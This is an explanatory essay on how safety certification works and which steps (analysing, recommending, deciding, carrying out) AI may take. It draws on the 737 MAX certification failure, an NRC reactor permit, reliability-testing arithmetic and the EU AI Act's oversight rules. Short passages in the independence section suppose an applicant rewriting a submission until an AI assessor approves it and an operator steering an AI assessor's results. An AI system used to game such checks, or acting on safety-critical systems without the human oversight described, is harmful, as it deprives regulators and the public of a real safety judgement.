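# AI in safety certification and critical infrastructure changes: what it may analyse and what people must decide

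## What is a safety certification, and who makes the decision?

Safety certification is a formal decision that a product, plant or organisation meets its safety requirements and may go into use. Governments require it for many safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include airliners, nuclear reactors, railway signals, pacemakers and the shutdown equipment of chemical plants. The name of the document varies by industry (a new aircraft design gets a type certificate, a reactor gets a permit and then a licence, and a medicine gets a marketing authorisation), but the process always involves two parties. The applicant is the company that asks for the certificate or licence and must show that it has met the requirements. The authority is the public body that grants or refuses it. In the United States, the Federal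 Aviation Administration (FAA) is the authority for civil aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the authority for civilian reactors.

The applicant must prove that its product is safe. For aircraft software in Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out how to do this in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Each piece of software has a level based on how bad the consequences of its failure would be. The applicant must satisfy every objective for that level, send EASA certain records and keep the rest available in case EASA asks for them. An applicant may propose a different method, but must then persuade EASA that the result is equally safe.

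Authorities certify whole systems in the setting where they will be used. The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane, because the harm software can cause depends on what surrounds it. A software tool is a program that engineers use to build, check or document a system but that never becomes part of it, such as a program that searches flight-control code for errors. Such a tool can still cause harm by missing an error, so authorities have separate rules on when engineers may rely on a tool without checking its output.

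### From requirements to sign-off

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses an autopilot as its running example to describe how engineers of flight controls and similar equipment get from an idea to a certificate. Bloomfield and Rushby have both worked for decades on showing that critical systems are dependable.

Work starts with the requirements. Engineers describe the surroundings in which the autopilot will operate: the airframe and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the pilots. They then write down what the autopilot must achieve, such as holding the aircraft within a certain range of an altitude, and decide later how it will do so. The applicant and the authority also need to agree on how the applicant will demonstrate compliance. For aircraft software, the applicant sets this out in a plan.

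The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. One example of a hazard is an autopilot pushing the nose down without being commanded to. Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, or that a given failure should not happen even once in the combined life of all aircraft of the type. They then check that the requirements cover every hazard, a step known as requirements validation. This tends to take several rounds because remedies bring hazards of their own. For example, if the designers add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, somebody has to consider what happens when it fails.

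The company meanwhile completes the detailed design, builds the system and verifies it. Verification consists mostly of code reviews, automated code analysis and a lot of testing. The more critical the system, the more independent the verifiers have to be of the developers.

The applicant gathers the results into a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that the autopilot is acceptably safe on this type of aircraft, and the rest of the case supports that claim. Not every industry uses the term, but the authority needs this kind of argument and evidence to work from. Reviewers who did not help build the system then look for flaws in the safety case. Finally, a person or body with the legal power decides whether the system may enter service. The sign-off is the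 recorded act by which a named, authorised person accepts responsibility for a safety decision.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace all such accidents to requirements validation, and often through it to earlier steps, including hazard analysis. They cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow. Bloomfield and Rushby give no count to support their sweeping claim about all modern accidents, but their reasoning is easy to follow. Testing can show that a system meets its requirements, but it is of little help if the requirements omit a deadly hazard.

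A certificate also covers the system as it was when the authority examined it. Afterwards engineers fix faults, replace parts and install new software, so every safety-critical industry has some form of change control, meaning rules for assessing, approving, testing and, if necessary, reversing changes to a working system. When a company modifies approved aircraft software, EASA expects a change impact analysis. The company identifies what will change, works out what else the change could affect, repeats any verification the analysis shows is needed, and summarises the result in its certification documents. A small edit can therefore take much more work to analyse than to program.

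### The Long Mott reactors

A recent American case involves all of these roles. Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, wants to build four Xe-100 reactors, designed by X-energy, beside Dow's Seadrift plant in Calhoun County, Texas. The helium-cooled reactors would together produce 320 megawatts of electricity, or 800 megawatts measured as heat, for the plant and the local grid.

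The company applied to the NRC for a construction permit on 31 March 2025. Its submission (Long Mott Energy, 2025) included general and financial information and a preliminary safety analysis report, the technical core of such an application. Part of the site description relied on regional data. The company promised to provide measurements from the site later and expected them to confirm the description. The NRC accepted the application for review on that understanding on 12 May 2025.

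NRC staff then spent well over a year on it. According to World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026), they examined the main design criteria, the preliminary design, the safety analyses, the research programme and the probabilistic risk assessment. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely various accident sequences are and how much harm each would do. The chapters on the site alone cover aircraft crashes, exploding vapour clouds from neighbouring facilities, dam failures, tsunamis and earthquakes. A separate environmental review ended in May 2026 with a finding of no significant impact.

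The staff published their conclusions on 30 October as the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026). They made five main findings:

1. The application meets the standards and requirements of the Atomic Energy Act and the Commission's regulations.
2. It generally follows the NRC's guidance for reactors of this kind, with some departures that the staff accept.
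3. Going by the preliminary design, there is "reasonable assurance" that the final design will conform to its design basis with adequate margin for safety.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the company can build the plant in line with the permit and the law.
5. The company has the money and the technical competence to build it.

Nobody could have computed all of these. The third is about a design that did not yet exist in final form, and the fourth and fifth are partly about how far to trust an organisation. "Reasonable assurance" is a legal standard, and somebody has to judge whether the calculations meet it.

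The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel, also reviewed the application. Congress set it up in 1957, by amending the Atomic Energy Act, to advise the nuclear regulator, and it cannot grant or refuse applications. The committee concentrated on the unusual or new parts of the safety case rather than repeating the staff's whole review. There were many such parts, because the NRC had never before approved a pebble-bed core or a reactor that operators refuel while it runs. The committee reported directly to the Commission on 16 October.

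A local group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, also took part by challenging the company's financial qualifications. In January 2026 a licensing board of three administrative judges agreed to hear two of its objections. The company soon added new financial information to its application, and the board dismissed both objections as moot. The group asked the Commission to review that dismissal. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), issued in August, the commissioners disposed of a related appeal by the company but took no position on the group's petition.

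The staff's evaluation ends by recommending that the Commission, the five-member body that heads the agency, make the safety findings that the regulations require for a construction permit. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026) gives 9 November 2026 as the date of the permit. Long Mott Energy may now build the plant, but it needs a separate operating licence to load fuel or run it. The decision to build rests with the applicant. According to *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026), Dow has not yet made that decision and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027.

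### Delegation

No authority has enough staff to make every finding itself, and the FAA delegates more openly than most. American law lets it authorise qualified private persons, called designees, to do the examination, testing and inspection that come before a certificate, and even to issue the certificate. Some designees are engineers, either independent or employed by a manufacturer, who may approve technical data within a defined speciality. The FAA also authorises companies to run units whose members make findings on its behalf. It supervises them and can withdraw the authority. The weakness of this system is that an engineer who makes a finding for the FAA may be paid by the company that wants the finding.

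The NRC has moved in a similar direction internally. The Atomic Energy Act requires it to hold a hearing on every application for a reactor construction permit, even when nobody objects. For many years the agency used this hearing to check whether its staff had reviewed the application adequately, sometimes with the commissioners themselves presiding. The Commission ended this practice in June 2026. Under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the agency's senior staff official conducts the hearings or delegates them to an office director. Each hearing is now a public meeting, which should normally take place early in the review. The commissioners argued that the law never required a second check. They also argued that a further formal check was "simply unnecessary" because the staff now have nearly 70 years of experience and consult both the Commission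 and the advisory committee during the review. They acknowledged that they were also under pressure, since they expect a wave of applications and have strict deadlines for each.

Long Mott had the new kind of hearing, but it came late because the application predated the policy. The NRC's *Mandatory Hearing for Long Mott Energy, LLC's Construction Permit Application* (2026) announced that the hearing would be held on the evening of 22 September at a community centre in Port Lavaca. The staff would give a presentation, followed by up to three hours of public comment, with five minutes for each speaker.

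By comparison, TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming went through a few months earlier under the old arrangement. The advisory committee supported the permit and the staff recommended it, according to the NRC order. The commissioners considered the issues from the hearing and voted to authorise the permit, and the agency's secretary called on them by name to affirm their votes, according to the NRC transcript. The staff then issued the permit on 9 March 2026 under the NRC order.

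The June policy delegates the hearing but does not give the staff the power to grant the permit. Still, commissioners no longer preside over a check of the staff's review, so they have one less chance to find fault with it, and the staff's recommendation presumably has more influence.

### Four kinds of work

The Kemmerer case separates four kinds of work that people often run together when they talk about AI "doing" certification.

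Analysing means finding out what is true of the system. Engineers do it when they search for hazards, calculate how an accident would unfold or compare a design with a rule, and the authority's staff do it when they check those calculations. Recommending means telling the person with authority what to do, as the NRC staff did when they advised the Commission to issue the permit. Deciding means accepting or refusing, with the power to do so and responsibility for the result. Carrying out means putting the decision into effect. At Kemmerer, the staff did this by issuing a document. Elsewhere, a technician might load new software into an aircraft, or an operator might open a circuit breaker on a power line.

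The line between analysis and decision is not always sharp. An FAA designee who approves a stress calculation is making a decision, though a small one. Analysis can also settle a question before it reaches the person who is supposed to decide, because that person cannot weigh a hazard the analysts failed to list. The 737 MAX is the obvious example, and a reason to be careful about assuming that analysis is harmless as long as a person signs at the end.

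Software has done part of the analysis for decades, and modern accident calculations depend on it. A language model, an AI model that produces text or code from a written request, can also draft the recommendation, and an AI program with access to a control system can carry out a change without human involvement. It is also technically possible for a company or an authority to let such a program make the decision. Every industry that certifies anything therefore has to determine which of the four steps (analysing, recommending, deciding and carrying out) AI may perform, and what people must check when it does.

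## Why is the final decision given to a person?

The law still leaves it to a person or a group of people to decide whether a system is safe enough, no matter how much of the analysis was done by software. One reason is that the evidence is seldom conclusive. For the most dangerous systems, nobody can run enough tests to show that they are as safe as they need to be.

### How much testing would be enough?

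A common requirement for the most critical equipment in an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system with exactly this failure rate has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

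Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). If this chance is only 5% and the system nevertheless gets through the t hours, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r. For any confidence level C, the required number of failure-free hours is

t = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is about 3, so showing that a system's failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years, and longer if any copy failed.

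In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a target ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They found that someone testing a single copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with some belief about the software and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees the software run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for at least as long again. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds of a million hours without failure,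 essentially has to believe the software is that reliable before the test starts.

Fixing faults as they appear has limited benefit, because the frequent ones appear first. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description of what it should do, but that description may be wrong about the real world.

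Authorities therefore certify on other grounds, such as how the engineers worked and whether they met the objectives for software of that level. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their earlier summary of DO-178B, then the aircraft-software standard. They had said that it demanded a very low failure probability, which nobody could prove a product had achieved, so the authority would use some other, insufficient method. Some people called this a caricature, while others used the same mathematics to defend the standard, arguing that it makes little sense to demand a demonstration that nobody can give. Certifiers have occasionally acknowledged this problem. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital flight controls, quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as saying that the authority could not fully verify the software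 of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

So a certificate rests on a judgement that the evidence is good enough. Nothing in the arithmetic requires the judge to be human.

### Testing an AI assessor

If an authority let an AI system approve designs by itself, the system's worst mistake would be to approve an unsafe one. The same formula applies, with unsafe designs in place of hours. To show with 95% confidence that the system approves fewer than one in 1,000 unsafe designs, testers would have to give it about 3,000 of them, and it would have to reject every one. If it approved one, they would need about 4,700 in total. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 without a mistake.

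Testing an AI assessor is a much easier task than running a flight computer for 340,000 years. The reliability target is lower, because most applicants do not submit deadly designs. Testing can also be faster relative to use. Butler and Finelli noticed that the impasse disappears for software that receives inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target, but only 16 days are needed if it receives one input a month. An AI assessor that rules on a few designs a month can likewise be tested much faster than it is used, even if each test takes an hour.

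The hard part is finding 3,000 designs that are known to be unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test's own answers were right. Accident investigations supply some known unsafe designs, though probably not thousands for any one kind of system, and the investigators' reports may be in a language model's training data. Testers would mostly have to plant flaws in sound designs, and they can plant only the flaws they think of. If experts had compiled such a test in 2017, they might well have labelled the Boeing 737 MAX acceptable and marked down any assessor that rejected it.

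Tests of a model also have to resemble the work it will do, but the designs that most need a careful decision are often the least like earlier ones, such as the first pebble-bed reactor the NRC approved. AI developers also replace their models often, and each change can introduce new faults, so a good record for one version is weak evidence about the next.

Human assessors could not pass this test either, because an FAA engineer will see nowhere near 3,000 fatally flawed designs in a career. They can point instead to the record of the whole system in which they work. The opening letter of the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a worldwide five-year average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, so it is hard to tell from this rate how often certifiers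 are right. They were wrong about the 737 MAX, and the FAA set up the review in 2019, with members from NASA and nine foreign authorities, to find out how the agency had come to certify the plane.

### How people approved the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX, its 12th derivative, in March 2017. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts affected by the changes, comply with the rules. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the MCAS software to counter this.

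MCAS worked when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high enough reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors made the software move the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Boeing first intended the function for high speeds, then extended it to low ones. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said it went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

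In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined how Boeing had rated the danger. Boeing classed failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determined how much protection the design needed. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it would be rare and might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload.

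This rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the trim wheel turning or the nose dropping, correct it immediately and, if the movement continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it never simulated the failed sensor that could set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, such a sensor also triggers a stall warning that shakes the control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much simpler emergency than airline crews would. After Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, it repeated the simulator evaluation and left the rating unchanged.

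The FAA might have caught this. It initially reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval back to Boeing, according to an investigation by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020). The same investigation concluded that Boeing had not told the FAA the "scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS (American Machinist, *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, 2020). The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

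The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents when MCAS changed, and that none of the documents Boeing submitted assessed MCAS as one complete function. According to the review, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for pilots during certification, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need did not fully know about MCAS either.

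On 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX because a newly fitted sensor was giving a false reading. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain's maintenance entry mentioned the warnings but left out this remedy. The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots kept countering it, but the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

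On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to a reading of 74.5 degrees just after take-off. The flight data suggest that the crew cut power to the electric trim, struggled to hold the nose up, and then restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

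The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months proved the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

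The FAA took back some of the work by keeping the compliance findings for the redesign instead of delegating them, and it completed the recertification on 18 November 2020, according to HSToday. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA reviewed safety issues that included the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands (FAA, 2021).

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and bars the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical design features until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. It also penalises companies whose supervisors interfere with employees doing the FAA's work. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule for changed aircraft.

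### Answering for the decision

A person who signs a certificate can lose a licence or a job, and in some cases face a lawsuit or a criminal charge. That risk gives the person a reason to refuse when an employer or a minister wants approval. Investigators can also question the person after a disaster. In its investigation of the 737 MAX, the House committee's staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews, including one with the aircraft's former chief project engineer. Investigators could re-run software on the same documents, which they cannot do with an engineer, but software has no licence or job to lose, and they could not hold it responsible for what they found.

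Responsibility does not have to fall on an individual, however. In October 2019 the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida repair firm that had supplied the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, because it had not kept proper records or shown that it had adequate facilities, equipment and trained staff. The law could punish a manufacturer or an authority that relied on a bad AI assessor in much the same way. Accountability therefore requires somebody to answer for each approval, but it is a weaker reason for them to do the assessing as well. Even so, fining a company years later is a poor substitute for an engineer refusing to sign the approval in the first place.

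### Accepting risk for others

The people who decide that a risk is acceptable are seldom the only ones exposed to it, and how much risk to impose on passengers or neighbours is a question of values. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about systems that nobody can show to be as reliable as required. Society might still choose to use such a system and accept a less stringent requirement, at least at first, but they thought the choice should then be "rightly cast in socio-political terms of acceptable risk". Bloomfield and Rushby likewise consider it part of safety engineering to ask who may declare a risk tolerable, and in what circumstances.

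The FAA faced such a choice after the Lion Air crash. It ordered changes to the flight manual in November 2018 and finished a risk analysis on 3 December. According to FlightGlobal, the agency concluded that the MCAS flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes if left uncorrected. Officials could not decide from that number alone whether to ground the aircraft at once or let it fly while Boeing prepared a correction. They let it fly, and in effect accepted the interim risk on behalf of passengers who had no say. They grounded it three days after the second crash.

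Even if society decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and writes it into a rule for a machine to apply, somebody still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate about a particular design. One failure per billion hours is already such a rule, but no test can show that a new system meets it. The NRC's standard of "reasonable assurance" also requires somebody to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

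Officials may not fill the gap wisely, and the winter of 2018 suggests that they will not. The better argument for giving them the task is that citizens can object at a hearing, challenge a decision in court or vote out the government that appointed the officials, as long as the officials really make the decisions.

### Independence and shared mistakes

Whoever makes the final decision should not depend on the party that benefits from approval. Human certifiers often lack this independence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who were making findings for the FAA, and the inspector general's office concluded that this arrangement did not ensure the engineers' independence. Even during the recertification of the 737 MAX, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots would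 react to an MCAS failure.

An assessor's independence depends on who controls it, whether it is a person or a program. AI has no salary or career for a manager to threaten, but whoever configures an AI assessor and chooses the documents it reads can steer the result. An applicant with access to the same model could also rewrite its submission until the model approved it. A manufacturer's own AI system might be less independent than its own engineer, who can contact the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted to protect such contact from retaliation.

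A widely used AI assessor could also repeat the same mistake across an industry. Engineers have long known that even separate checks can fail together. In experiments where different teams each wrote a version of the same program, the versions failed together more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

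Shared weaknesses can make a second check much less effective. Suppose two assessors each miss one unsafe design in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same design once in 10,000. Now suppose all their mistakes fall among the hardest 2% of unsafe designs, where each assessor has an independent, even chance of seeing the flaw. Each still misses one in 100 overall, but both miss the same design once in 200. If the applicant and the authority use the same model, the second check could catch almost none of the flaws that the first one missed.

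People also share mistakes. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and it had taken one of them from FAA guidance. The NTSB issued its recommendations in 2019, before the investigations were over, because manufacturers were still using the same process for other aircraft. People in a profession do vary somewhat, and the foreign authorities on the review panel questioned assumptions that Boeing and the FAA had both accepted. But a flaw in an AI assessor would be easier to correct once found, since its operators could replace every copy and use the new version to recheck all past approvals. The danger is that in certification, nobody may find the flaw until an accident.

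### Blame without control

The person who signs can also become a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator of an automated system takes the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

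Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, does not dispute that the driver was distracted. His point is that people cannot stay alert for long while they watch a machine that nearly always works, so a law that relies on such watching sets them up to fail. (Experiments on reviewers of AI-written work point to related problems.)

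The pilots of the 737 MAX were in a similar position. When Boeing rated the hazard, it relied on them to counteract a function that their manual did not describe. After the crashes, some commentators questioned their competence, but the House committee's staff noted that both captains had flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

Htin describes the bind of social workers who use predictive software: people blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule it and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it proves biased. A certifier could be in much the same bind if they had a strict deadline and a safety case of several thousand pages, written by one AI system and checked by another, and they would usually sign. There would still be a name on the certificate, but the accountability argument assumes that the signatory could have found the problem and refused.

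### Permanent, temporary or already a formality

If the case for a human decision rests on accountability, the final decision should stay with people permanently, however accurate AI assessments prove to be, because an AI system cannot lose a licence or stand for election. This argument is convincing about who must be accountable, but it leaves room for delegation. An authority's leaders could decide, publicly and under their own names, to let a particular AI system approve a particular class of minor changes, much as the FAA lets designees approve technical data. The leaders would then be accountable for that choice.

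Whether it would be reckless to let an AI system make the final decision depends on how well the system performs, so people who accept such delegation tend to see the requirement for a human decision as temporary. They could realistically collect enough evidence to support delegating small, frequent decisions whose mistakes show up soon and do little harm, because 3,000 cases with reliable answers might accumulate within months. There may never be that many cases for new reactors and airliners.

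Advocates of AI can fairly reply that people have not met this standard either, and that both should face the same test. Comparing them takes far fewer cases. If people miss one planted flaw in five and an AI system misses one in twenty, testing each on 100 cases would usually reveal the difference. That result would be a strong reason to use the AI system as a reviewer. It would be much weaker evidence of how well the system finds flaws that nobody had thought to plant, which are the ones that bring down certified aircraft.

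The best-supported view is that human sign-off is sometimes already a formality and needs repair. In the 737 MAX case, which involved no AI, people with full legal authority approved software that the regulator's own specialists did not understand. The 2020 Act tries to repair this by getting the facts and assumptions to the regulator before it delegates a finding.

Htin proposes other measures for decisions that people make with AI. Reviewers would record their own reasoning before they see the system's answer and then reconcile the two. The system would show when a case lies outside its training data, and the organisation using it would train staff on examples of the system's failures. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

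These repairs are worth making whether people keep the final decision permanently or only for now, but they take time. A reviewer who must form an opinion before opening the AI's draft loses much of the time the draft was meant to save, and authorities that turn to AI because of a backlog will be tempted to skip that step.

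## What do laws, professions and AI developers reserve for people?

Some rules require a person to make the safety decision, others require a person to review a machine's output, and others only make somebody responsible for the result. An engineer who signs an AI-written stress calculation without reading it breaks a rule that requires review, but if the rule only makes the engineer responsible, nobody has grounds for complaint until the part fails.

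Most rules that require a human decision are older than modern AI. Lawmakers and agencies writing specifically about AI have usually asked for less than a human decision, and much of what they have written is a draft, a recommendation or a law that does not apply yet.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places some of its heaviest duties on the AI systems it classes as high-risk. One of them is human oversight. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

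- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to look less hard for what it missed;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The developer has to provide for these only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

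None of this requires a person to approve anything. An AI system could run a water network by itself and comply with Article 14, as long as a competent person could follow what it was doing and step in. Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for power, water or transport.

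Htin objects that laws of this kind require a human to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. This is slightly overstated for Article 14, which is mostly about what overseers must be able to understand and do, but he is right about the likely result. A developer could plausibly comply by providing a good manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, because the article does not require anyone to test whether overseers notice when the system is wrong. Htin also mentions a California bill, SB 833, that would go further than the EU by requiring human approval before an AI system carries out an action in critical infrastructure.

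### Which systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists AI systems for critical infrastructure as high-risk only if their developers intend them as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to narrow the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems whose malfunction would endanger health and safety. This exception could cancel much of the exclusion in critical infrastructure,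 because a serious mistake by a program that shifts electricity between lines to save money, for example, could cut power to a hospital.

The European Commission has tried to settle such cases in its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on which it took comments until 23 July 2026. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the Commission's examples. A system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, as is a pressure sensor in a water network. A system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk if other equipment handles the core safety functions, nor is a program that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance, provided that the existing safety systems keep working independently.

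Under the draft, a government must also have formally designated the operator as a critical entity, so the same software at a utility without that designation would fall outside this category.

A company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human approver. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines only the intended purpose matters. One of the Commission's own examples fits poorly with this. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that offers insights into traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. If control-room staff nearly always follow the second system's recommendations, the difference in risk may be small.

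A safety component has to be part of a product or system, which is the important limit for certification. A language model that drafts a reactor's hazard analysis is only a software tool, so Article 14 would not normally apply to it, even if its omissions were dangerous.

### When the Act applies

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices.

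Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including those sold later. A private utility could therefore install a grid monitor in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14, if the developer had sold the first one in 2027 and had not changed the design since. AI developers seldom keep a design unchanged for that long, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

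Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules, which leaves it some freedom over how much human oversight to require. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a similar arrangement, under which the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation. Those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

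### Responsible charge

American states license professional engineers and require a licensed engineer's seal on many designs that affect the public, such as those for bridges and water works. Engineers may seal a document only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must personally make the engineering decisions, or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design does not meet this definition.

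NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from the society's ethics board, applies the definition to an environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired. The engineer used unfamiliar AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, then checked its key facts against journal articles. The engineer also used an AI drafting tool to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, but gave them only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

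The board did not object in principle to AI drafting either document. It accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into the software without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It judged the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had sealed them without being in responsible charge.

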